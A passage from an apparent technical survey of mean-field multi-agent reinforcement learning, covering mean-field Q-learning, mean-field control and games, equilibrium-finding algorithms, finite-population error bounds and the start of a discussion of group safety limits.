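$$Q_i(s,\mathbf{a})=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k}Q_i(s,a_i,a_k).$$

They then write each action as a list of zeros with a single 1 in the place of the chosen action. The average of the neighbours' lists, $\bar a_i=\frac1K\sum_k a_k$, gives the fraction of neighbours taking each action. Every neighbour's action is this average plus a deviation, $a_k=\bar a_i+\delta_k$. A Taylor expansion around the average gives

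$$Q_i(s,\mathbf{a})=Q_i(s,a_i,\bar a_i)+\nabla Q_i(s,a_i,\bar a_i)\cdot\frac1K\sum_k\delta_k+\frac{1}{2K}\sum_k\delta_k^{\top}H_k\,\delta_k,$$

where the gradient is taken with respect to the neighbour's action and $H_k$ holds the second derivatives at a point between $\bar a_i$ and $a_k$. The middle term is exactly zero, because deviations from an average add up to zero. The last term is generally not zero, and the method drops it. What remains is $Q_i(s,\mathbf{a})\approx Q_i(s,a_i,\bar a_i)$.

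Yang and colleagues show that each product $\delta_k^{\top}H_k\delta_k$ lies between $-2M$ and $2M$, where $M$ limits how fast the slope of $Q_i$ can change. They argue that these products tend to cancel when the neighbours are alike. When the actions are separate options such as "up" and "down", however, the average of pairwise values depends only on how many neighbours chose each option, so using $\bar a_i$ adds no error beyond that of the pairwise assumption.

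The pairwise assumption rules out effects that depend on several neighbours at once, such as three robots blocking a doorway that fits only two. In practice, a neural network learns $Q_i(s,a_i,\bar a_i)$ and can represent such a threshold, because its output can depend on $\bar a_i$ in any way. But $\bar a_i$ does not show which neighbour took which action.

The learning rule is Tan's independent update with one more argument:

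$$Q_i(s,a_i,\bar a_i)\leftarrow(1-\alpha)\,Q_i(s,a_i,\bar a_i)+\alpha\big(r_i+\gamma\,v_i(s')\big).$$

Here $v_i(s')$ is the value of the next state, averaged over agent $i$'s own policy and its neighbours' likely actions. The agent chooses actions by a softmax, which gives each action a probability proportional to $\exp(Q_i(s,a_i,\bar a_i)/\tau)$. Raising the temperature $\tau$ moves the choice from nearly greedy to nearly random. The choices are circular because each agent needs the others' average action before it can choose its own. The algorithm therefore starts from the previous average, has every agent choose an action, and then computes the new average.

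Yang and colleagues illustrate the rule with nine agents on a three-by-three grid that wraps around at the edges. Each agent points up or down and receives a reward of −2 if none of its four neighbours points the same way, 2 if all of them do, and a value in between otherwise. The neighbours have 16 possible patterns of action but only five possible averages. If an agent and all its neighbours point down, its reward is 2. With $\alpha=0.1$, an estimate of 0.82 then rises to $0.82+0.1\times(2-0.82)\approx0.94$.

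In a larger test, each agent picks a whole number from 0 to 9, and the team's objective depends on the total $x$ through $x\,e^{-(x-400)^2/200^2}$. Every method did well with 100 agents, but that version is easy because the objective peaks at a total of about 445 and random choices already give an average total of 450. With 500 agents, random choices give a total of about 2,250, where the objective is practically zero. At 500 and at 1,000 agents, mean-field Q-learning and an actor-critic version of it learned a good allocation, while four other methods, including independent Q-learning and a method with a centralised critic, failed to learn at all.

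Results were less one-sided in a simulated battle between two armies of 64 agents. Mean-field Q-learning beat independent Q-learning, but independent Q-learning did far better than the mean-field actor-critic method.

The algorithm has been proved to converge, but only under strict conditions. In every one-step game met during training, the equilibrium must be either the best outcome for everyone or a saddle point, where no agent gains by changing its strategy alone and none is hurt when the others change theirs. The pair of actions worth 7 in the climbing game is neither. Yang and colleagues report that the algorithm seemed to converge in practice without this condition. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) classes the averaging of neighbours' actions as a modelling choice, not a limit theorem, because the method never lets the population grow.

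These agents are not independent learners as Jordan and colleagues use the term, because each one sees the state and its neighbours' actions. In the number-picking test, the mean-field agents also shared a critic during training.

### Mean-field control

Mean-field control does take the population to infinity. Let $\mu_t(s)$ be the fraction of agents in state $s$ at time $t$. All agents use the same policy $\pi_t(a|s,\mu_t)$, which reads an agent's own state and the distribution. The population then moves according to

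$$\mu_{t+1}(s')=\sum_{s}\sum_{a}\mu_t(s)\,\pi_t(a|s,\mu_t)\,P(s'|s,a,\mu_t).$$

The sum covers every way an agent can reach $s'$. Each term multiplies the fraction of agents in a state by the probability that they take a given action and the probability that the action leads to $s'$. *Mean-Field Approximation of Cooperative Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning (CMARL)* (Mondal, Aggarwal and Ukkusuri, 2022) uses a slightly more general version, in which transitions also depend on the distribution of actions, $\nu_t(a)=\sum_s\mu_t(s)\pi_t(a|s,\mu_t)$.

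An epidemic model in Guo and Laurière (2026), *Optimization Frameworks & Learning Algorithms for Discrete-Time Mean Field Games*, illustrates the update. Healthy people either go out or keep their distance, and those who go out catch the disease with a probability proportional to the fraction already infected. Suppose that fraction is 20%, the constant of proportionality is 0.5, and a quarter of the infected recover at each step. If every healthy person goes out, each falls ill with probability 0.1, and the infected fraction becomes $0.8\times0.1+0.2\times0.75=23\%$. If only half of them go out, it becomes 19%. These fractions are exact in an infinite population, even though each infection is random.

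The distribution therefore behaves like the state of one large deterministic system. Gu, Guo and colleagues (2020), in *Mean-Field Controls with Q-learning for Cooperative MARL*, use this to turn the whole problem into a single-agent one. Its state is the distribution $\mu$. Its action is a decision rule $h$, which gives the probabilities of the actions in every individual state. Its reward is the population average,

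$$r(\mu,h)=\sum_s\sum_a\mu(s)\,h(a|s)\,r(s,a,\mu),$$

and its next state is $\Phi(\mu,h)$, which is the population update with $h$ in place of the policy. The optimal values satisfy

$$Q(\mu,h)=r(\mu,h)+\gamma\max_{h'}Q\big(\Phi(\mu,h),h'\big).$$

The action has to be a whole rule because the agents move together. The value of one person going out today depends on who else goes out under that rule.

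Q-learning on the distribution applies this equation to observed transitions. The controller announces a rule, sees the average reward and the next distribution, and updates $Q(\mu,h)$. Both outcomes are deterministic, so the controller needs to observe each pair $(\mu,h)$ only once to learn them. Changes in the other agents' behaviour don't make the problem non-stationary, because the rule they follow is the controller's action.

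Distributions and rules are continuous, so a table cannot hold a value for every pair of a distribution and a rule. Gu and colleagues store values for a finite set of pairs and estimate the rest from nearby ones using kernel regression. Their convergence rate depends on the numbers of individual states and actions, but not on the number of agents. Suppose an agent has five states and two actions, and the controller rounds every fraction and probability to the nearest 5%. There are then 10,626 distributions and about 4.1 million rules, or more than 40 billion pairs. With ten individual states, there are about 10 million distributions. The curse of dimensionality therefore applies to the number of states each agent can be in rather than to the number of agents.

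Gu and colleagues find that their algorithm beats existing multi-agent methods in simulations of traffic congestion with more than about 50 agents. They also prove that the error from treating a group of $N$ agents as infinite shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt N$. Mondal and colleagues extend the approach to problems that limit the population's average cost.

### Mean-field games

Mean-field control assumes that every agent follows the assigned policy. Agents with their own interests might prefer a different one. Lasry and Lions, and separately Huang, Malhamé and Caines, developed mean-field game theory for this case in the mid-2000s.

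In a very large population, one agent's choices have no visible effect on the distribution. An agent can therefore take the flow $\mu=(\mu_0,\mu_1,\dots)$, the whole sequence of distributions over time, as given. Let $J(\pi;\mu)$ be the expected total reward of one agent that uses policy $\pi$ while the population follows the flow $\mu$. For a fixed flow this is an ordinary single-agent problem. An equilibrium is a policy $\pi^*$ and a flow $\mu^*$ that meet two conditions:

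1. *Best response.* No policy does better against the flow: $J(\pi^*;\mu^*)\ge J(\pi;\mu^*)$ for every $\pi$.
2. *Consistency.* The flow $\mu^*$ is the one that results when every agent uses $\pi^*$.

Write $\mu^\pi$ for the flow that results when everyone uses $\pi$. The two conditions together say that $\pi^*$ is a best response to $\mu^{\pi^*}$, which makes it a fixed point: start from $\pi^*$, work out the flow it produces, find a best response to that flow, and $\pi^*$ is again an answer. The contrast with control fits on two lines:

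$$\text{Control:}\quad \max_{\pi}\,J(\pi;\mu^{\pi})\qquad\qquad \text{Game:}\quad J(\pi^*;\mu^{\pi^*})=\max_{\pi}\,J(\pi;\mu^{\pi^*})$$

In the control problem, changing the policy also changes the flow. In the game, the flow stays put while one agent considers its alternatives.

For a finite horizon and finitely many states and actions, Guo and Laurière show that an equilibrium exists whenever rewards and transition probabilities vary continuously with the distribution. There may be several. A condition due to Lasry and Lions guarantees a single equilibrium flow. It requires that the distribution not affect the transitions, and that for any two different distributions $\nu$ and $\nu'$ over state-action pairs,

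$$\sum_{s,a}\big(r(s,a,\nu)-r(s,a,\nu')\big)\big(\nu(s,a)-\nu'(s,a)\big)<0.$$

Roughly, options become less attractive as more agents choose them. Traffic often fits this description, but a herd that gathers for protection from predators does not. Guo and Laurière give an example of such a herd with several equilibria, one for each equally good gathering place.

### Two roads, two answers

Garrido-Merchán solves a classic traffic problem, Pigou's network, as both a game and a control problem. A large population of drivers chooses once between two roads. Road A takes $m$ hours, where $m$ is the fraction of drivers who use it. Road B always takes one hour.

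In the game, road A is faster whenever $m$ is below 1, so every driver's best response is to take it. The only consistent value is therefore $m = 1$, where everyone takes road A, the trip lasts an hour, and nobody can save time by switching.

In the control problem, a planner chooses $m$ to minimise the average time,

$$m\cdot m+(1-m)\cdot1 .$$

The derivative is $2m-1$, so the best choice is $m=\tfrac12$. Half the drivers take half an hour and the other half take an hour, for an average of 0.75 hours. The average travel time in the game's solution is $4/3$ times as long.

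The two answers differ because a driver who joins road A slows down everyone already on it. Each driver ignores that delay and compares $m$ with 1. The planner compares $2m$ with 1, since each extra driver spends $m$ hours travelling and adds $m$ hours in total to the other drivers' journeys. The game also has a potential function, $\tfrac12m^2+(1-m)$, and drivers who switch whenever it saves them time behave as if they were jointly minimising it. This function is lowest at $m=1$, so independent learners that each try to increase their own reward would approach the game's answer, even though the planner's is better for the group.

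The planner's solution is not stable among self-interested drivers either, since any driver on road B would save half an hour by switching roads. It suits a fleet with one owner better than a city of commuters.

### Finding an equilibrium

The planner can find the best split by Q-learning on the distribution. In a problem with one time step, this means trying different splits and recording the average time. A game generally has no single score to maximise, so algorithms for games search for a fixed point.

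The most direct method is fixed-point iteration. It starts with a guessed flow, computes a best response to it, works out the flow that results if every agent uses that response, and repeats. If the flow stops changing, both equilibrium conditions hold. The iteration is certain to converge if each round shrinks the distance between any two flows by at least a constant factor. Best responses often break this condition because a tiny change in the flow can change which action is best.

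Suppose there are two identical roads, and the travel time on each, in hours, equals the fraction of drivers using it. At equilibrium, half the drivers use each road. If 60% start on road A, road B is faster, so the best response moves everyone to B. Road A is then empty, so everyone moves to A, then back to B. The iteration never settles, and every round puts all the drivers on the same congested road.

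One remedy is to move only part of the way towards the new flow. With a step of 10%, the fraction on road A goes from 60% to 54%, then 48.6%, then 53.7%, and keeps oscillating around 50%. Replacing the best response with a softmax removes the sudden flips. In this example, with temperature 0.1, the softmax version converges for any step below one third. But a softmax gives some probability to worse actions, so in general its fixed point is only close to an equilibrium.

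Fictitious play computes a best response to the average of all past flows in each round, so the average changes by smaller steps over time. From a 60% start, the average fraction on road A goes 60%, 30%, 53%, 40%, 52%, 43%, 51%, approaching one half. Each best response still sends everyone to one road or the other, so the useful output is the average flow. If this flow includes actions as well as states, one can convert it into a policy the same way as an occupancy measure. Guo and Laurière warn that if the distribution affects the transitions, this policy may not reproduce the average flow exactly.

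Online mirror descent skips the best response. It evaluates the current policy against the flow that the policy itself produces, adds the resulting values to a running total, and takes a softmax of the total:

$$\bar Q^{(k+1)}=\bar Q^{(k)}+\alpha\,Q^{(k)},\qquad \pi^{(k+1)}(a|s)\propto\exp\big(\bar Q^{(k+1)}(s,a)/\tau\big).$$

With $\alpha=\tau=1$, the fraction on road A falls from 60% to 55%, then 53%, then 51%. Near the even split, the iteration is stable only for $\alpha$ below 4. If the congestion penalty were ten times as large, $\alpha$ would have to be below 0.4.

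Guo and Laurière compared the algorithms on a simulated concert room, a 15-by-15 grid where people are drawn towards one end but dislike crowding. They measured exploitability, which is how much one agent could gain by switching to a best response while everyone else kept to the policy. It is zero at an equilibrium. After 1,000 rounds, plain fixed-point iteration was still oscillating at high exploitability. Partial steps of 1% also ended in oscillation when movement was exact, but exploitability kept falling when movement was noisy. Online mirror descent with a step of 0.1 reached the lowest exploitability, 0.0077 with exact movement and 0.00075 with noisy movement.

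When the crowding penalty was ten times larger, the same step size failed and a step of 0.01 worked, which is broadly consistent with the two-road arithmetic. Fictitious play then did best in the noisy room, at 0.17 against 0.48 for mirror descent. No algorithm did best in every experiment, and the step size mattered as much as the choice of method.

Proofs of convergence for fictitious play and mirror descent rely on special structure, such as the Lasry–Lions condition or a potential. When agents are attracted to crowds, taking smaller steps does not make up for the lack of such structure. Guo and Laurière show that, for a softmax choice between two equal options, an even split is unstable at every step size if the attraction is strong enough relative to the temperature.

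These algorithms are all attractive because the computation they require need not grow with the population. On a small road network with 50 drivers, 20 rounds took about 120 seconds with a standard method for finite games and 0.076 seconds with mean-field mirror descent. The comparison did not include a check that the two results were equally accurate.

### Who has to know what

| Method | To learn the policy | To act |
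|---|---|---|
| Mean-field Q-learning | The state, own rewards and neighbours' actions | The state and the neighbours' recent average action |
| Q-learning on the distribution (control) | The full distribution, the average reward, and authority to set one rule for everyone | Own state and the current distribution |
| Fixed-point iteration and fictitious play (games) | A model or simulator good enough to compute best responses, and the flow that each policy produces | Own state and the time |
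| Online mirror descent (games) | The value of the current policy, and the flow it produces | Own state and the time |

In both mean-field games and mean-field control, an agent can often act without observing the population. If chance averages out, the starting distribution and the policy determine $\mu_t$ in advance, so knowing the time is enough to know the distribution. This fails when a random event affects everyone at once, such as a storm that closes several roads. Carmona and Laurière (2026), in *Mean Field Reinforcement Learning*, stress that such common noise keeps the agents' outcomes linked however large the population is. The distribution is then random too, and a policy that ignores it may respond to conditions that no longer hold.

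Guo and Laurière call a policy "decentralised" if it depends only on time and the agent's own state, so the word describes how the policy is executed, not how it is learned. Carmona and Laurière describe their approach as "centralized learning leading to decentralized execution", with a central controller coordinating the policies. In *Safe Model-Based Multi-Agent Mean-Field Reinforcement Learning*, Jusup, Pásztor and colleagues (2024) compute one policy for a representative agent and give it to the entire fleet before each episode. Their method also keeps the fleet's distribution within safety limits. Researchers have developed versions in which the agents of a finite population learn separately, but the standard algorithms assume a single computation for all the agents.

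In principle, every agent that knew the model could run that computation itself and reach the same policy, provided there is only one equilibrium. Guo and Laurière tested a game with at least three equilibria, using an optimisation-based solver started from random points near a chosen one. Even from the closest starting points, only 65% to 75% of runs ended nearest to the chosen equilibrium, and most of the others went to a different one. Agents that solved such a game separately could therefore choose policies from different equilibria, and those policies together might not form an equilibrium.

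## How accurate mean-field learning is, and when it breaks down

Mean-field methods compute a policy for an infinite population and then apply it to a finite one, where the predicted fractions are no longer exact. If each robot goes to zone A with probability ½, the fraction there typically differs from one half by about 5 percentage points in a group of 100 and by 0.5 points in a group of 10,000. The typical error for $N$ robots is $1/(2\sqrt N)$, so halving it takes four times as many robots. The approximation is good unless these errors grow over time.

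The case for it rests on four premises: the agents are interchangeable, they influence one another only through their distribution, they respond smoothly to it, and there are many of them. Mondal and colleagues write the first two as a single equation,

$$r_i(\mathbf{s},\mathbf{a})=r(s_i,a_i,\mu^N,\nu^N),$$

where $\mu^N$ and $\nu^N$ are the actual fractions of the $N$ agents in each state and taking each action. The function $r$ on the right is the same for every agent, and the transition probabilities have the same form. "Smoothly" means that a small change in the distribution changes rewards and transition probabilities by at most a proportional amount. A doorway that jams as soon as 30% of the robots are near it breaks this premise, because a single robot can tip the balance. Without smoothness an equilibrium need not even exist, as Yardim, Goldman and He (2024) point out in *When is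 Mean-Field Reinforcement Learning Tractable and Relevant?* The argument also needs the agents' random events to be independent of one another, since otherwise they do not average out.

### The bound and its proof

For the cooperative problem, Gu and colleagues turn these premises into a theorem. Let $V_N(\pi)$ be the average discounted reward per agent when $N$ agents all use policy $\pi$, and $V_\infty(\pi)$ the same quantity in an infinite population. Then

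$$\sup_\pi\big|V_N(\pi)-V_\infty(\pi)\big|\le\frac{C}{\sqrt N},$$

where $\pi$ ranges over policies that respond smoothly to the distribution. No policy's value is off by more than $C/\sqrt N$, so the best policy for the infinite population is within $2C/\sqrt N$ of the best shared policy for the real group. The constant $C$ does not depend on $N$, but it grows with the square roots of the numbers of individual states and actions. Mondal and colleagues prove a bound of the same order for problems with constraints.

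The proof follows the expected gap $d_t$ between the group's actual distribution and the predicted one, measured by adding up the absolute differences over all states. The gap starts at zero, and two things happen to it at each step. The agents draw their actions and next states separately, which adds fresh noise of order $1/\sqrt N$. The existing gap also carries over, because agents who see a slightly different distribution act and move slightly differently. Together,

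$$d_{t+1}\le\kappa\,d_t+\frac{B}{\sqrt N},\qquad \kappa=(1+2L_P)(1+L_\Pi).$$

$L_P$ limits how strongly the transition probabilities respond to the distribution, $L_\Pi$ does the same for the policy, and $B$ is a constant. For $\kappa>1$ the solution is

$$d_t\le\frac{B}{\sqrt N}\cdot\frac{\kappa^t-1}{\kappa-1}.$$

Since rewards are smooth, the error in the reward at time $t$ is at most a constant times $d_t$, plus another term of order $1/\sqrt N$ for the randomness in the actions. The last step sums these errors with weights $\gamma^t$.

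The gap can grow like $\kappa^t$ while the weights shrink like $\gamma^t$, so the total is finite only if $\gamma\kappa<1$. The theorem makes this demanding assumption. At $\gamma=0.9$, $\kappa$ must be below 1.11. Then, even if the policy ignores the distribution, moving 10% of the population from one state to another must change an agent's chance of reaching any given state by no more than about half a percentage point. Gu and colleagues used $\gamma=0.5$ in their experiments.

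The constants are also conservative. With 100 agents, five states, two actions and $L_P=0.05$, the bound on $d_t$ exceeds 2 at the second step, even though two distributions can differ by at most 2. If the five states are equally likely, the actual noise from one step is about 0.16. The theorem is therefore better evidence for how the error shrinks with $N$ than for how large it is in a particular fleet.

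### Small groups

The theorem compares policies that all the agents share, but in a small group, sharing a policy can itself reduce performance. Suppose two identical robots in the same state must divide two jobs. If each independently picks job 1 with probability $p$, they choose the same job with probability $p^2+(1-p)^2$, which is at least one half. A joint controller would assign one job to each. With thousands of robots this matters less, because random choices split the group almost evenly.

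In a game, small numbers cause another problem. *Towards Scaling Reinforcement Learning to Massive Populations* (2026) states the usual premise that changing one agent's policy leaves the population flow unchanged. In a group of ten, one agent can shift the distribution by a tenth. Yardim, Cayci and He (2025), in *A Variational Inequality Approach to Independent Learning in Static Mean-Field Games*, work out what this costs in games with a single state and payoffs between 0 and 1. If everyone plays the mean-field equilibrium, no agent can gain more than

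$$\frac{4L}{\sqrt N}+\frac{(4+2\sqrt2)L}{N}$$

by switching, where $L$ limits how fast payoffs change with the distribution. The $1/\sqrt N$ term comes from random fluctuations, while one agent's own influence contributes only to the $1/N$ term. With $L=1$, the bound is 0.47 for 100 agents, almost half the payoff range, and 0.04 for 10,000.

The congestion simulations also give a rough idea of how large a group must be before Gu and colleagues' mean-field method outperforms its rivals. Deep PPQ, a rival deep reinforcement learning method, earned the highest reward when fewer than 35 senders shared a communication link, and the mean-field method took the lead above 40. The crossover partly reflects Deep PPQ's decline as the group grew, so it does not measure the approximation error alone.

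### When small deviations grow

The factor $\kappa^t$ in the proof might have been an artefact of a crude argument. Yardim, Goldman and He show that for games it is not. They study how much an agent in the finite game could gain by abandoning the mean-field equilibrium. Let $L$ now be the largest factor by which one population update can stretch the difference between two distributions. Up to constants, their results are:

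| Game | Condition | Possible gain from switching |
|---|---|---|
| $H$ steps | $L=1$ | At most $H^3/\sqrt N$ |
| $H$ steps | $L>1$ | At most $H^2L^H/\sqrt N$ |
| $H$ steps | A particular six-state game, with $N$ below the order of $2^H$ | At least $H$ |
| Discounted, with a constant distribution | $L\le1$ | At most $(1-\gamma)^{-3}/\sqrt N$ |
| Discounted, with a constant distribution | A similar six-state game, $\gamma>0.71$ | At least $N^{-\log_2(1/\gamma)}$ |

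In the six-state game, half the agents start on the left and half on the right. Every two steps they choose between two actions and are then redistributed between the sides. The probability of going to a side depends on how many agents are on each side, and goes from 0 to 1 as the relevant fraction passes through a narrow band around one half. In an infinite population the split stays exactly even, and the only equilibrium is to choose actions at random.

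A finite population can't be relied on to split evenly. The first draw produces an imbalance of at least about $1/\sqrt N$ with probability at least one tenth, and the expected imbalance then grows about fivefold every two steps. Among 10,000 agents, an imbalance of 1% becomes 5% after two steps and 25% after four, and soon everyone is on the same side. The rewards then make random choice a poor policy, and the loss builds up at every later step. Multiplying the population by 100 delays the collapse by only about three steps. Leaving constants aside, the mean-field solution needs about a million agents to be reliable for 20 steps and a billion for 30.

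Yardim, Goldman and He note that the finite game does have another simple policy, the same at every step, that leaves an average possible gain per step of only order $(\log N)/H$. The mean-field calculation does not find this policy because the split in that calculation is never uneven.

In the discounted version of the example, with $\gamma=0.9$, the lower bound also falls slowly. Halving it takes about 96 times as many agents, compared with 4 times under the $1/\sqrt N$ rate. These are worst cases, and they don't arise in many models. If the distribution affects rewards but not transitions, a population update cannot increase the difference between two distributions, so $L\le1$. Road congestion that changes travel costs can fit this description, but a crowd in which people follow the majority through a door probably does not.

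### Equilibria that are hard to compute

An accurate approximation is useful only if someone can solve it, and removing the number of agents from the calculation does not guarantee that. Yardim, Goldman and He prove that finding an approximate equilibrium of a mean-field game is PPAD-complete in general, which makes it as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium of an ordinary two-player game. This holds even when the game has only two time steps, its transitions do not depend on the population, and every detail of it is known.

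One of the proofs shows why by turning any two-player game into a mean-field game. Half of a large population starts in a state labelled "player 1" and the other half in a state labelled "player 2". In the first step, each agent chooses one of its player's strategies and moves to a state that represents it. In the second step, the agent receives the average payoff of that strategy against the strategies chosen by the other half. An equilibrium of this mean-field game gives an equilibrium of the original game, so a fast method for solving the mean-field game would also solve the two-player game quickly. The rewards in this construction are linear in the population distribution, and for such rewards the proof does not rule out a method that is fast when only moderate accuracy is required. With more general smooth rewards, the problem is hard even at a fixed accuracy.

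In games with a constant population distribution, finding a distribution that remains unchanged under a given policy is already PPAD-complete, even though it involves no optimisation. Many learning algorithms assume that the population converges under every policy, and this result suggests that the assumption will be hard to drop. The known efficient methods all rely on some structural assumption, such as the Lasry–Lions condition.

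### Agents that differ

Fleets often mix several kinds of robot. The standard fix is to make an agent's type part of its state, so that the same reward and transition functions can treat types differently. This makes the agents interchangeable again, but a controller must then track a separate distribution for each type. With five zones and each distribution rounded to the nearest 5%, going from one type to three raises the number of combinations from 10,626 to about 1.2 trillion. Each type also needs many members for its random fluctuations to average out, which is impossible if every robot is its own type.

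Agents can also differ in whom they affect. A car responds to nearby traffic, not to the average over the whole city. Graphon models handle this by giving each agent a position between 0 and 1 and using a function $W(x,y)$, the graphon, for the strength of interaction between positions $x$ and $y$. Agent $i$ then responds to its own weighted distribution,

$$g_i(s)=\frac{\sum_{j\ne i}W(x_i,x_j)\,\mathbf 1\{s_j=s\}}{\sum_{j\ne i}W(x_i,x_j)},$$

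where the indicator $\mathbf 1\{s_j=s\}$ is 1 if agent $j$ is in state $s$ and 0 otherwise. In a traffic model, $W$ might fall exponentially with distance. If $W$ is constant, the ordinary mean field returns.

The $1/\sqrt N$ rate still holds with this change. Hu and colleagues proved it for cooperative graphon problems in 2023. For games, *Extended Graphon Mean-Field Games in Discrete Time* (2026) shows that an agent who switches policy gets nearly the same value in the finite game as in the infinite one. This result requires the rest of the population's policies to vary smoothly with position, but the agent who switches may use any policy.

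Computing a separate average for every agent takes a lot of computation. *Graphon Mean-Field Subsampling for Cooperative Heterogeneous Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Anand, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2026) instead has each agent sample $\kappa$ others, with those that influence it more strongly more likely to be chosen. The resulting policy falls short of the optimum by order $1/\sqrt\kappa$, up to logarithmic factors. In the paper's simulated warehouse, rewards rose steadily with $\kappa$. The data needed grows like $\kappa^{|S||A|}$, where $|S|$ and $|A|$ are the numbers of individual states and actions. With five states and two actions, halving the error requires quadrupling $\kappa$, which multiplies the data by $4^{10}$, or about a million.

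Graphons describe dense networks, in which each agent's number of neighbours grows with the population. If each robot meets only three neighbours, the average over those three stays noisy no matter how many robots are in the warehouse. Methods for such sparse networks rely instead on influence fading with distance along the network.

### Shocks that everyone shares

Suppose each of 10,000 robots has a 10% chance of stopping in a given hour. If they stop independently, the fraction that stops stays close to 10%, with a standard deviation of 0.3 percentage points. If instead there is a 10% chance that a power cut stops them all, the average is the same but the standard deviation is 30 percentage points, and adding robots does not reduce it.

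Carmona and Laurière handle such common noise by assuming only that agents are independent given the shared shocks. The finite group still approaches a limit as it grows, so shared shocks do not rule out mean-field control, but agents must observe the distribution to react to a shock such as a power cut.

### Independent learners in a large population

The results so far concern a policy that has already been computed. *Policy Mirror Ascent for Efficient and Independent Learning in Mean Field Games* (Yardim, Cayci and colleagues, 2022) studies whether $N$ agents can find a mean-field equilibrium by themselves. Each agent sees only its own states, actions and rewards, whereas Jordan and colleagues let independent learners see the shared state. Earlier algorithms usually needed a simulator that could put the population into any chosen distribution. Here the agents learn from one continuous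 run, without such a simulator.

All agents begin with the same highly random policy and repeat a two-part cycle.

1. *Estimate.* Every agent keeps its policy fixed and learns the value of its own actions. It waits several steps for the population to settle, uses one observed transition to make the update

$$Q_i(s,a)\leftarrow Q_i(s,a)+\beta\big(r+h(\pi_i(s))+\gamma Q_i(s',a')-Q_i(s,a)\big),$$

and then waits again. $\beta$ is a learning rate, and $h$ is a regulariser, a bonus for keeping the policy random.

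2. *Improve.* All agents change their policies at the same moment. In each state, the new action probabilities $u$ maximise

$$\sum_a u(a)\,Q_i(s,a)+h(u)-\frac{1}{2\eta}\|u-\pi_i(s)\|^2.$$

The last term discourages large changes, and a larger $\eta$ permits bigger steps.

The cycle addresses the moving-target problem by keeping every agent's policy fixed while the agents estimate, so old and new observations measure nearly the same thing. The agents never communicate, but they must agree on the schedule beforehand.

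The convergence theorem requires several conditions. Rewards and transitions must be smooth. Under every fixed policy, the influence of the population's starting distribution must fade at a steady rate. Each agent must keep giving every action some minimum probability and must be able to reach every state within a bounded time. The regulariser must be strong enough that each full cycle brings policies closer to the equilibrium. After on the order of $1/\varepsilon^{2+a}$ steps, up to logarithmic factors, each agent's policy is then within $\varepsilon+O(1/\sqrt N)$ of the equilibrium policy on average. The constant $a\ge0$ depends on the problem and is zero if the game is smooth enough. If a central controller keeps all the policies identical, the number of steps is of order $1/\varepsilon^2$. With $a=1$, halving $\varepsilon$ takes about eight times as much data without a controller and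 four times as much with one.

Independent learners need the extra data to keep their policies similar. In a mean-field equilibrium, all agents use the same policy, but separate learners receive different random samples, so their policies drift apart. Each agent's estimates then describe a population that no longer matches the one the theory assumes, and the error carries into the next cycle. Longer estimation phases keep the drift small. Yardim, Cayci and colleagues say the higher rate may come from their method of proof rather than from independence itself.

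The more serious limitation is the regulariser. The agents converge to the equilibrium of a game that gives them a bonus for acting randomly, and the proof does not hold if that bonus shrinks to zero. Suppose one action has reward 1, another has reward 0, and the bonus is $h(u)=-\sum_a u(a)^2$. The best policy in the altered game takes the second action a quarter of the time, however much data the agent has. The agent would keep taking that action even if it were dangerous.

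### Learning without a strong regulariser

The 2025 paper by Yardim, Cayci and He removes this limitation for games with a single state, such as choosing a route to work every morning. It replaces the strong regulariser with monotonicity, the single-state counterpart of the Lasry–Lions condition on crowding. The convergence theorem for Markov potential games does not cover all monotone games, because some, including a three-action example in the paper, have no potential.

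In the easier version, each agent sees a noisy payoff for every action after each round, including those it did not take. It updates its policy by

$$\pi_i^{t+1}=\mathrm{Proj}\big((1-\tau\eta_t)\,\pi_i^t+\eta_t\,r_i^t\big),\qquad \eta_t=\frac{1}{\tau(t+2)},$$

where $r_i^t$ lists the observed payoffs and $\tau$ is a small positive number. The factor $1-\tau\eta_t$ keeps the agents together without communication. Any two agents face the same expected payoffs, so only noise separates their policies, and the factor shrinks the existing difference in every round. The average squared difference falls in proportion to $1/t$.

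After $T$ rounds, the most an agent could expect to gain by switching is of order

$$\frac{1}{\tau^2\sqrt T}+\frac{1}{\tau\sqrt N}+\tau.$$

Here $\tau$ can be as small as the data and the population allow. With unlimited data, the best choice is $\tau=N^{-1/4}$, and the error is then also of order $N^{-1/4}$. Based on upper bounds, halving the error takes 16 times as many agents, compared with 4 times as many if the population simply adopted the computed equilibrium.

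Commuters usually learn only how long their own route took. For that case the bound becomes, up to logarithmic factors,

$$\frac{N^{3/4}}{\sqrt T}+\frac{1}{N^{1/4}}.$$

The first term falls to the size of the second only when $T$ reaches about $N^2$. For 1,000 commuters, that is a million rounds, or more than 2,700 years of daily trips. Yardim, Cayci and He report good results in experiments on city traffic and on access to the Tor anonymity network, so learning may be much faster in practice than the bound guarantees. They knew of no comparable guarantee for finite groups of independent learners in monotone games with changing states.

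## What a safety limit means for a group, and why separate learners break it

Kushwaha and colleagues use a limit on the distance between two drones to illustrate the extra difficulty of safe decentralised learning. Each drone also has limits that involve no other agent, such as a maximum motor torque. How much difficulty a limit causes separate learners depends on which agents' behaviour counts towards it and when it must hold.

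### Whose behaviour counts, and when

*Learning Safe Control for Multi-Robot Systems* (Garg, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), a survey of robot teams, distinguishes local safety properties from global ones. Local properties, such as speed limits and obstacle avoidance, depend on one agent's state. Global properties, such as keeping robots apart or keeping their radio network connected, depend on the joint state. The distance between robots involves only two of them, while the network's connectivity can depend on all of them.

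Garg and colleagues count a team as safe only if it stays within its limits at all times. As with a single agent, a limit can instead hold only on average or with high probability, and each kind can apply to one agent, a pair or a whole group:

| | On average | With high probability | At every step |
|---|---|---|---|
| **One agent** | A phone's mean transmission power stays below a set level | A robot reaches its charger in time on 99% of trips | A motor never exceeds its maximum torque |
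| **A pair** | Two robots block each other at most once a day on average | Two drones keep their distance throughout 99.9% of flights | Two cars are never in the same junction at once |
| **The whole group** | A fleet's mean electricity use stays within its budget | A zone is overcrowded on at most 1% of days | A drone network always stays connected |

Probability limits become stricter for each pair of agents as the group grows. Suppose a fleet of ten drones may have a collision on at most 1% of flights. The fleet has 45 pairs, and the simplest way to guarantee the limit is to keep each pair's risk below 1/45 of 1%, or about 0.02%. A fleet of 100 has 4,950 pairs, so the same method limits each pair's risk to about 0.0002%.

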